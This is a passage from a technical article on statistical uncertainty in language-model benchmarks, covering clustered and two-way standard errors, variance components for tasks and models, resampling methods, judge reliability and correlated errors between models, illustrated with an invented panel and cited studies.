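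The estimate is also too low on average. Deviations from the average must sum to zero over the whole benchmark, so if there is only one family, its total is always zero. With 12 independent families of equal size, the formula gives on average 11/12 of the true variance. The shortfall is much larger when family sizes are very unequal. Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, so the overall average is close to Django's own average and its deviation looks small. If differences between repositories are the main source of error, the repository sizes imply that the formula gives less than half of the true variance, which makes the standard error about a third too small.

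Qiu measured how unreliable a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories becomes when there are few repositories. Each trial estimated a submission's score on all 500 SWE-bench tasks from 40 of them. The bootstrap intervals contained the correct score 91% of the time when the 40 tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With only one repository, every resample drew the same repository, so the interval had no width. Ordinary intervals, which ignore clustering, still contained the correct score 83% of the time in that case.

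Statistical corrections for small numbers of clusters include the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations to simulate other outcomes. Qiu points out that these methods help but still get all their information from the clusters in the sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal approximation, including clustered ones, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It instead proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. The model works better with small samples because it assumes a form for that variation, but the assumption is hard to confirm with only a few clusters.

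Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from earlier evaluations. With an estimate from ten other submissions, widened intervals contained the correct score 94% to 95% of the time, even when all 40 tasks came from a single repository. Planning an evaluation this way adds no expense when earlier results are public. But the ten submissions attempted the same 500 tasks, drawn from 12 repositories, so they provide no information about other repositories. Analysts can also limit the influence of a large family by giving its tasks less weight, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does in its time-horizon data.

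Accounting for clustering barely changes the estimates of some quantities. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score on a leaderboard overstates the leader's ability, given that luck helps decide who comes first. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 1.12 percentage points when they redrew tasks individually and 1.16 when they kept tasks from the same repository together. The difference is probably small because a repository that is easy for one submission tends to be easy for its rivals too, which hardly affects who comes first. However, the clustered estimate is imprecise because it relies on only 12 repositories.

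### Similar difficulty and residual correlation

Two tasks can have similar results without being dependent. Results on a chess puzzle and a tax question will correlate across the 20 models of the invented panel simply because strong models tend to solve both. That correlation reflects differences between models and doesn't make one model's score less precise.

Tasks can also be equally difficult without being dependent. Suppose a benchmark always has 100 easy tasks, which a model solves 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. A new edition with another 100 easy and 100 hard tasks would give almost the same score, because the fixed mix removes the variation in difficulty. The 200 tasks therefore measure the score as precisely as about 556 tasks drawn at random from the same mixture. An analyst who treated the two difficulty levels as families would find a correlation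 of 0.64 within them and wrongly conclude that the effective sample size is about three.

Qiu came across this trap in MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no template labels. Grouping the problems by subject and level gave a correlation of 0.40, and the design effect predicted fairly well how much the score varied when each draw took problems from only 12 of the 35 groups. Difficulty mattered only because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one draw to the next. When every draw kept the same mix, ordinary intervals contained the correct score 99% of the time. Difficulty also explains part of the correlation within SWE-bench repositories, which falls from 0.034 to 0.012 once difficulty is accounted for. With a correlation of 0.012, the 500 tasks would be worth about 200 independent tasks instead of 93.

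*Residual correlation* is the correlation that remains after accounting for model ability and task difficulty. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for it in the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six theories of what the benchmarks measure, including a single general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a combination of both. They fitted each to hundreds of small random samples of questions, then tested whether adding a link between any two questions would improve the fit.

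All six theories underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are correlated, and the benchmark labels explained little of the correlation the theories missed. The combined theory scored 0.84 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual threshold for a good one. It still scored 0.80 when Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks.

They explain how a trait that nobody meant to measure can produce these links. Suppose models differ in how reliably they put their answers in the required format, and call this trait z. If question j depends on the trait with strength b<sub>j</sub> and question k with strength b<sub>k</sub>, the two have a residual covariance of

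$$b_j b_k \mathrm{Var}(z).$$

All questions that require the format are then linked, whatever their subject.

The effect of a model's skill with question formats on the effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. This skill stays the same from one set of questions to the next, so it adds no uncertainty to the model's score on new questions of the same kind. But it does add error to an estimate of the model's mathematical ability, and more questions in the same format will not average that error away. If format skill accounts for 5% of the variance of each result, the effective sample size for estimating mathematical ability cannot exceed 20 independent questions, however many are asked in that format.

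The evidence for residual correlation is good, but it does not give a count of independent questions. Hardy and colleagues note that their test cannot identify the cause of a link, and with thousands of models even a trivial link can be statistically significant. The test also treats the models as independent, although many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they correct for it only in other parts of the analysis. Some links between questions may therefore come from families of models that share quirks.

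Entries from the same contributor also tend to score alike. Hardy and colleagues divided the variance of scores among several sources. Differences between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor, defined by the account that submitted a model and by whether the model and its base are still available, accounted for about 9%. That is more than the model's architecture (4%) or the way its makers tuned and deployed it (2%). The contributor's share remained larger than the architecture's when the researchers used finer or coarser categories. It can reflect training data, computing power or tuning methods, so it can't be attributed to a single cause.

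### Errors that shift every score

A scoring mistake can affect all tasks at once. A grader may be too lenient, a time limit too short, or an answer key systematically wrong. If the mistake shifts every task's score by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too, and the deviations from the average are unchanged. Clustered standard errors and bootstraps use only those deviations, so neither can reveal the error, however many tasks the benchmark has.

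The error still limits what a score is worth. If σ² is the variance of a result and the shared error varies from one reasonable scoring method to another with variance τ², the variance of the average over n independent tasks is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. In the invented panel, one model's score on new tasks had a standard error of 3.2 points when task families were ignored, which gives an effective size of 238 attempts. A shared scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise the standard error to 4.4 points and cut the effective size to 128. With that scoring error, the effective size could not exceed 278 even with unlimited tasks.

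Estimating τ² requires information from outside the benchmark, such as a second grader or stricter tests. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests used to grade solutions to 251 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and found that the original tests had inflated success rates. Among repositories with at least 20 problems, the share of problems whose tests were strengthened ranged from 28% for scikit-learn to 82% for Astropy. Clustering by repository can capture part of the effect of such differences, but it misses any inflation the repositories share.

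Zhou and colleagues faced the same limit. LeetCode's judge rejected 7.3% of their runs for taking too long, and the same code can pass or fail depending on the judge's timing. Where the timing varies at random between runs, the estimate of p(1 − p) includes its effect as luck. But LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive either, and may accept wrong programs. Zhou and colleagues had no stricter tests to measure how often this happens, so their intervals leave out this source of error.

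A shared scoring error matters most for absolute scores and for comparisons between benchmarks. If it affects two models equally, subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same tasks removes it. If the grader favours one model's style of answer, the bias remains in the difference, and neither pairing nor clustering will reveal it.

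## Tasks crossed with models: separating the sources of variance

Clustered standard errors group results in one way, such as by task family or repository, which is enough for a single model's score. An average over many models has to account for two groupings, because every cell in a panel shares its task with some cells and its model with others. In the invented panel, each cell shares its task with 19 other cells and its model with 199. Statisticians call tasks and models *crossed* when every model attempts every task.

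Clustering by task alone or by model alone misses some of the correlation between results. Clustering by task treats a model's results on two different tasks as independent, even though a strong model tends to do well on both. Clustering by model ignores that a hard task lowers every model's result. Merging the two groupings doesn't work either, because it would put the whole panel in a single cluster. Any two cells are linked through a third, which has the task of one and the model of the other.

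### The variance of an average over tasks and models

The usual solution splits each result into parts. For attempt k by model j at task i,

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + t_i + m_j + (tm)_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here μ is the overall success rate, t<sub>i</sub> is how much easier the task is than average, and m<sub>j</sub> is how much stronger the model is than average. The next part, the *interaction*, is how much better the model does on this task than expected from its strength and the task's difficulty, perhaps because it trained on similar tasks. The last part is luck in the attempt. Each part except μ averages zero and has its own variance, called a *variance component*.

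With I tasks, there are only I separate values of t, so their average has variance σ<sub>T</sub>²/I, however many models attempt each task. The same reasoning applies to the J models, the IJ combinations and the K attempts at each combination. If the parts are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJK}.$$

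Suppose the invented panel has the components below. They add up to 0.20, the variance of a single attempt when the overall success rate is about 28%. (The earlier figures of 0.20 and 0.05 described one model that succeeded on half its attempts.)

| Source | Variance component | Separate draws | Contribution to the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.06 | 200 | 0.0003 |
| Models | 0.03 | 20 | 0.0015 |
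| Task-by-model interaction | 0.05 | 4,000 | 0.0000125 |
| Attempts | 0.06 | 20,000 | 0.000003 |

The total variance is about 0.00182, which gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Models have the smallest variance component but contribute 83% of this total, because there are only 20 of them.

Each cell averages five attempts, so its variance is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.06/5 = 0.152. Dividing this by 0.00182 gives an effective size of about 84. The 4,000 cells therefore estimate the average of models in general about as precisely as 84 independent cells would, each with its own task and its own model. Unlimited tasks would leave only the contribution from models, and the effective size would be 0.152/0.0015, or about 101. Doubling the number of tasks would raise the effective size from 84 to 92, while doubling the number of models would raise it to 144.

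Correlations between pairs of cells lead to the same conclusion. Two cells that share a task have a correlation of 0.06/0.152, or 0.39, while two that share a model have a correlation of only 0.20. Shared models still reduce the effective sample size more, because each cell shares its model with 199 other cells and its task with only 19.

The effective size again depends on whether the analyst treats tasks and models as fixed or as samples.

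| What a repeat would draw afresh | Standard error (points) | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, models and attempts | 4.3 | 84 |
| Models and attempts | 3.9 | 100 |
| Tasks and attempts | 1.8 | 482 |
| Attempts only | 0.2 | about 50,700 |

Clustering by task alone gives the standard error of 1.8 points. That is correct for the average of these 20 models on new tasks, but it is less than half the correct standard error for a claim about new models.

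### What the formula assumes

According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), a similar decomposition requires that the random effects be independent of one another, that the sampled conditions be *exchangeable*, and that effects be additive, with interactions between at most two factors.

Tasks are exchangeable if shuffling their labels would leave the statistical behaviour of the panel unchanged. Tasks grouped into families are not exchangeable, and neither are models when some share a developer. In the invented panel, shared developers would matter more than task families, because they would reduce the effective number of models below 20 and so increase the largest variance term.

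Adding effects is also awkward for success rates, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a strong model solves a medium task 73% of the time and a weak one 27%, a gap of 46 points. On an easier task the rates might be 98% and 88%, a gap of only 10 points. The linear model counts this change in the gap as an interaction, although neither AI model is unusually suited to either task.

This does not invalidate the formula for the variance of the average. In *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, McCullagh (2000) derives the same formula by assuming that tasks and models are each exchangeable and that cells that share neither a task nor a model are independent. Neither assumption requires a linear scale. The scale matters when an analyst applies the variance components to other models. If a new generation solves nearly every task, its results will bunch near 100% and all four components will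 shrink.

The formula also leaves out shared scoring errors and the effects of any other choice held fixed across the panel, such as temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

### Estimating the components

In a complete panel, an analyst can estimate the variance components by hand. The figures in brackets are the values the invented panel would give on average.

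1. Estimate luck from the spread of repeated attempts within cells, as for a single model (0.06).
2. From each cell's success rate, subtract its task's average and its model's average, and add back the overall average. The variance of what remains, with a small correction for the averages already subtracted, is the interaction plus a fifth of the luck (0.062). Removing the luck leaves the interaction (0.05).
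3. Find the variance of the 200 task averages (0.0631) and subtract a twentieth of the remainder from step 2, which gives the task component (0.06).
4. Find the variance of the 20 model averages (0.0303) and subtract a two-hundredth of that remainder, which gives the model component (0.03).

For the standard error alone, there is a shortcut. Write s<sub>T</sub>² for the variance of the task averages, s<sub>M</sub>² for that of the model averages and s<sub>R</sub>² for the remainder. The unbiased estimate that McCullagh gives is then

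$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{s_T^2}{I} + \frac{s_M^2}{J} - \frac{s_R^2}{IJ}.$$

The subtraction is needed because the remainder adds to the spread of both sets of averages, so the first two terms count it twice.

As with a single model, one attempt per cell is not enough to isolate luck, which here can't be separated from the interaction between task and model. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, leaves out the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language for this reason. The shortcut still works, because it needs only the combined variance from luck and the interaction.

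Real panels usually have missing scores, and simple averages then mix up model strength with task difficulty. Analysts therefore fit a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates all the components together from the available scores. Hardy and colleagues used one to estimate the variance shares in *AI Cartography* and let the effects vary with model size. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* suggests comparing a mixed-effects model's results with those from clustered standard errors. Such a model usually assumes that all pairs of observations within a cluster are equally correlated, and a disagreement between the two methods is a sign that they are not.

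The model component is the most influential number in the invented panel and the hardest to estimate, because it comes from only 20 model averages. If model strengths are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of 0.03 has a 95% interval from about 0.017 to 0.064. The effective size of 84 could therefore be from about 53 to 118, however many tasks the panel has. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptive and not to generalise beyond the models tested.

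### Two-way clustered standard errors

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extend clustered standard errors to crossed data without requiring a mixed-effects model. For a panel, their method has three steps:

1. Compute the variance of the average with tasks as clusters.
2. Compute it again with models as clusters, and add the two.
3. Compute it with single cells as clusters, and subtract.

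The first step includes every pair of results that share a task, and the second includes every pair that share a model. Pairs from the same cell share both and are counted twice, so the third step subtracts one of the two counts. In the invented panel, the resulting variance estimate averages 0.000316 + 0.001516 − 0.000038 = 0.001794, close to the true 0.001816. The same method works for regression coefficients, such as a yearly trend. Nested groups don't need further terms, because the analyst can cluster at the highest level, for example by task family instead of by task.

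Cameron and colleagues simulated data with 20 clusters in one direction and 100 in the other. Tests that treated the errors as independent rejected a true hypothesis 63% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Two-way clustering reduced the rate to below 9%. Clustering in only one direction could be worse than not clustering at all if it was the wrong direction for the variable being tested.

They found the same problem in real data on the earnings of 1.36 million American women between 1979 and 1999. They invented a law, assigned it to states and years at random, and tested whether it affected earnings. Without clustering the standard errors, they found a significant effect in 93% of trials. Clustering in one direction still gave false positives in more than 17% of trials, and two-way clustering reduced the rate to 8.9%.

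The method relies on having many clusters in both directions, so it is less reliable for a panel of 20 models, even one with thousands of tasks. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a common minimum. Cameron and colleagues reduce the problem by taking critical values from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller number of clusters. For the invented panel, this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.09, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 8.9 points, compared with 1.2 points if all 4,000 cells were independent.

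The subtraction in the third step can also make the estimated variance negative. Cameron and colleagues say this is rare in their experience, and happens mainly when there are few clusters and clustering in one direction would have been enough. When it happens, they suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors.

### Redrawing rows and columns

A bootstrap is useful when there is no simple formula for the variance, as with a model's rank or the fit of a complicated curve. The most obvious version, redrawing single cells, breaks up the rows and columns and treats every cell as independent. For the invented panel's average, it would give a variance about 48 times too small.

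*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a bootstrap that redraws tasks and models separately. For the invented panel, an analyst would draw 200 tasks and, independently, 20 models, both with replacement, and keep the cell for each pairing of a drawn task with a drawn model. If a task is drawn twice and a model three times, their shared cell appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses the same procedure for psychology experiments, with participants and words in place of models and tasks.

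Owen tested the method on about 100 million film ratings from Netflix customers. So many ratings are of the same film that redrawing single ratings would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,200. Ratings averaged 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays, a gap small enough that it might have depended on which films and customers happened to be in the data. Across ten redrawn datasets, the average gap was about eight times its standard deviation, so the choice of films and customers did not explain it.

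The row-and-column bootstrap is approximate. It triples the contribution of the interaction and luck, because it adds variation from redrawing rows, from redrawing columns and from both together. Owen therefore describes it as mildly conservative, meaning that its intervals are slightly too wide, but that description assumes many rows and columns. Redrawing 20 models also understates the variance between models by a twentieth, and in the invented panel this error is larger than the one from the tripling. McCullagh's exact formula gives an average bootstrap variance of 0.00177, slightly below the true 0.00182.

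McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme whose redraws don't depend on the results can fix this completely. The unbiased estimate involves a subtraction, so it can be negative in some panels. McCullagh shows that the same is true of any estimate that is quadratic in the data and converges to the right value as the panel grows. A bootstrap variance is also quadratic in the data, but it can never be negative because it is the variance of an actual set of recomputed averages. It is therefore not guaranteed to converge to the right value.

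The proof matters little in practice for capability panels, because the bootstrap fails badly only when tasks barely differ in difficulty and models barely differ in strength. Even then, it makes the variance about three times too large. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, regard this as far more acceptable than an underestimate by a factor of thousands. They also extend the method to more than two factors by giving each task, model or other unit a random weight and multiplying the weights. With three factors, the method can overestimate the last term by up to a factor of seven.

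### Generalizability theory and agent leaderboards

*Generalizability theory* is the branch of educational measurement that uses variance components to plan and interpret tests. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the theory concerns how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher would accept equally. Researchers estimate the components in a first study, then use them in a second to predict how precise other designs would be.

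The theory distinguishes two kinds of error. *Absolute error* is the error in a score itself, and *relative error* includes only what can change the order of the models. In the invented panel, one model's score on new tasks has an absolute error of 2.5 points and a relative error of 1.8, because shared task difficulty cancels as it does in a paired comparison. The reliability of a ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \text{relative error variance}}.$$

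This is 0.99 for the invented panel. The same data can therefore rank these 20 models very reliably but be equivalent to only 84 independent cells for estimating the average of models in general.

Reliability estimates are uncertain when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, the software around a model that manages its steps and tools. From 60,112 scored evaluations, Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score as 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

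*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to leaderboards for AI agents, using 30,859 task attempts from 22 benchmarks. Most of the data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where 54 models ran in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks covering work such as web navigation, software engineering and customer service. Each attempt involves a task, a model and a scaffold, so the analysis includes scaffold as a third crossed factor.

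The nine benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, reliability was only 0.148 to 0.841. The difference comes from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. A buyer choosing a complete system wants the score to include this, but for someone comparing the models themselves it is error. With n<sub>I</sub> tasks and n<sub>A</sub> scaffolds, the relative error variance for models is

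$$\frac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_{IMA}^2}{n_I n_A},$$

where the first term is the interaction of models with tasks, the second is their interaction with scaffolds, and the third is everything specific to one combination of all three. More tasks shrink the first and third terms but not the second. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

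Suppose each model in the invented panel ran in just one scaffold, and a third of the model component, 0.01 out of 0.03, reflected how well the model and scaffold suited each other. The panel's reliability would still be 0.99 for ranking systems, but 0.66 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise the second figure only to 0.67. This source of error could not be detected from the data, because no model ran in more than one scaffold.

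Hardy and colleagues also considered ranking models across agent tasks in general. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Some models do unusually well on a particular benchmark, and adding benchmarks averages out this advantage, while adding tasks from the same benchmark does not. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but the researchers project that about 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would give a reliability of 0.71.

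As a check, they compared their estimates of model strength with rankings on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Their estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models.

It follows from the formula that more tasks can't remove scaffold effects, but the estimated limits are much less certain. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds are also not a random sample, because designers often develop them for a particular benchmark. The figures are on the log-odds scale, which avoids the bounds of 0 and 1 on rates, so they don't exactly match the reliability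 of published percentages. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, and it will be low even on a good benchmark if they are all close in strength.

### Judges as a limit that more items cannot lift

Many benchmarks ask open-ended questions and use a language model to judge the answers. Like any grader, a judge distorts the ranking only if it favours certain systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this preference by having nine judges score the same answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), for a total of about 350,000 judgments.

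Each judge scored each answer three times so that random variation could be separated from the other sources of variance. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an exact copy of the earlier response, because the service relaying the requests had saved it. If Anand had not noticed, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent.

Let σ<sub>s</sub>² be the variance between systems and σ<sub>sj</sub>² the variance of the interaction between systems and judges. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can't exceed

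$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this limit was 0.600 for the full panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798. On the other three question sets, it ranged from 0.829 to 0.929. The conventional standard for reliability is 0.8, so one good current judge can be enough for most of these sets, but not for MT-Bench, where reaching 0.8 with 30 questions takes five current judges.

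The scoring instructions matter at least as much as the number of judges. The figures above come from a generic 0-to-5 scale. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers instead, the single-judge limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

The limit rose to 0.986, close to the maximum of 1, when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The interval ran from 0.934 to 1, and this part of the study covered only 11 systems. Comparing answers in pairs also introduces a bias from their order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this by running every comparison in both orders. If they kept to a single order, adding questions would only let them measure the bias more precisely.

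Additional judges may also add less information than the same number of independent judges would. In a further experiment with five openly available judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Agreement within a family is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between families, although mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed.

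## Models that share developers, base models and training data

The estimate that the invented panel is equivalent to 84 independent cells was calculated as if its 20 models were independent. But they come from only five developers, and models from different developers may share training data. Correcting the estimate requires a value for the correlation between models, a term researchers use for several different quantities.

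*Raw agreement*, the share of tasks on which two models get the same result, is weak evidence of whether the models are related. In the earlier benchmark of 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, if every model solves the easy tasks 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time, two unrelated models will both succeed or both fail on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the tasks. Two fair coins would match 50% of the time. The correlation between the two models' results is 0.64 across all the tasks, but zero within the easy tasks and within the hard ones.

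On a multiple-choice test, *agreement when both models are wrong* is how often two models pick the same wrong option on the questions they both miss. It leaves out questions that either model answers correctly, so two models don't look related just because both are good. However, unrelated models can still agree often, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options gets 80% of the wrong answers and the other two get 10% each, two unrelated models will agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the questions they both miss, compared with 33% if all three were equally tempting.

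*Residual correlation*, the correlation that remains after adjusting for task difficulty and model ability, is zero in the example with easy and hard tasks, as it should be for unrelated models. But analysts usually estimate a task's difficulty from the average of the models in the panel, so any weakness that all the models share counts as difficulty. The residuals on each task then sum to zero. With 20 models and equal variances, this forces the average correlation between models to be −1/19, whatever they have in common. Residual correlations can therefore show that some models are more alike than others, but not how much all the models have in common.

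The right measure depends on the question. Agreement on wrong answers matters when models vote or check each other's work. Residual correlation matters when estimating how hard a particular task is for models in general, because each model's special aptitude for the task is then a source of error. The tendency of a developer's models to be strong or weak together matters when estimating the average success rate of models in general. Task-by-task agreement doesn't measure this tendency, since two models can have the same score and fail on different tasks. Most published correlations are task-by-task, so they can't be used directly in the calculation for the average.

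### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face data cover 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the data from Stanford's HELM cover 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand.

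| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Correlation of errors against human ratings |
| Average pair of models | 42% | 60% | about 0.65 |
| Random choice | 13% | 33% | 0 |
| Effect of a shared company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Effect of a shared architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated | not estimated |
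| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

On HELM, models from different companies agree 27 percentage points more often than chance, and models from the same company agree about two points more often than that. An analyst who groups models by company will therefore fail to account for most of the agreement above chance.

On HELM, accuracy affects agreement more than company does, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging as they improve. But agreement can also rise with accuracy because the mix of missed questions changes. For example, a test might have 100 four-option questions, ten of them so misleading that every model gives the same wrong answer. On the other 90, models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. Two models that each miss half of those 90 would agree on about 54% of the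 questions they both miss. Two models that each miss a tenth would agree on about 94%, because almost all the questions they both miss are the misleading ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between questions or between wrong answers.

The résumé figure has a different weakness because the researchers calculated each model's error by subtracting the same human rating from the model's rating. Any mistake in the human rating therefore appears in every model's error and makes the errors correlate. Kim and colleagues note that the human ratings are subjective.

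The standard errors in the regressions are also probably too small. The Hugging Face analysis has 60,726 pairs, but they come from only 349 models. Each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and no adjustment for this appears in the regression tables.

Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Because many models choose some of the same wrong answers, they estimate chance agreement for each pair from how often the other 36 models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Because pairs that share a model are not independent, they calculate uncertainty by resampling whole models instead of the 703 pairs.

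In the résumé data, the effective number of models also depends on what they are used for. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used language models to choose, about 20% got none, the same share as if five or six firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. If the 20 ratings are instead averaged to estimate an applicant's fit, their correlation of 0.65 makes them equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ratings.

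### Errors in numerical estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) calculated effective numbers directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

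They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to the answer. For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance across questions. Two answers from the same model therefore correlate at 0.906. Two answers from different models correlate at 0.591. The usual formula gives the value of 30 answers in each case:

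$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} = 1.10, \qquad \frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.591} = 1.65.$$

Thirty answers from one model are worth 1.10 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth 1.65. However many answers came from different models, they would be worth no more than 1/0.591, or about 1.7, independent answers.

Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. When groups of five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a group fell by 93%, but the error they shared remained almost unchanged.

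These are errors in numerical estimates, not success rates, and they determine how close an average of many answers comes to the true value. They do not imply that a panel of 30 models is equivalent to 1.65 models for estimating an average success rate. In such a panel, a question that misleads every model counts as a hard task, and its effect belongs to the task component of the variance. The correlations also arise across questions, whereas a model's repeated answers to the same question are almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

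Fortuna and Bertalanič could explain only part of the shared error. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern accounted for a median of 17% of the variance in a model's average errors. Mistakes in the answer key contributed little. The rest of the shared error may come from training on similar text or from the questions themselves. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the figures may not apply to the most capable models.

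### Do models from the same family resemble one another more?

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of family. The models' average errors correlated at 0.833 within families and 0.825 between them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Kim and colleagues, however, found effects of company and architecture. Bugaud (2026) also found a family effect in *Hidden Clones*, which tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. On VQAv2, the main benchmark, models' results on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The gap was similar on two other benchmarks.

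These findings are compatible because models in a "family" can be more or less closely related. The largest family in *Hidden Clones* includes three fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, which are nearly copies of one another. The Hugging Face leaderboard also has many adaptations of shared base models, and Kim and colleagues found that company had a larger effect there than on HELM, which focuses on larger companies. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, models in the same family were mostly different sizes or versions that a developer trained separately.

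How much more alike related models appear than unrelated ones also depends on the outcome measured. Related models may favour the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, while the size of an error on a Fermi problem depends mainly on the question. When unrelated models already correlate at 0.825, the correlation between related models can't be much higher. A study of only 15 models could also easily miss a modest effect.

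The effective number of models in Bugaud's data depends heavily on how question difficulty is treated. Based on the full table of correlations for VQAv2, the 17 models are worth 1.75 independent ones. If models in the same family were no more correlated than models from different families, the figure would be 1.79, so family membership barely changes the count. But the correlations come from raw results, and some of the 0.53 correlation between families only reflects that some questions are easier than others. If all of it does, removing the effect of difficulty leaves a correlation of zero between families and (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.30, within them, and the 17 models are worth about 11.

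Bugaud's own estimate of 2.5 to 3.6 effective voters comes from counting dimensions, which does not measure the variance of an average. A more direct test of redundancy compared a vote among all 17 models with a vote among the best model from each of the eight families. On VQAv2, the eight models scored 86.63% and the 17 scored 86.70%. The two votes tied on a second benchmark, but the smaller group scored 0.7 points lower on a third, which requires reading text in images.

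### Counting models in groups

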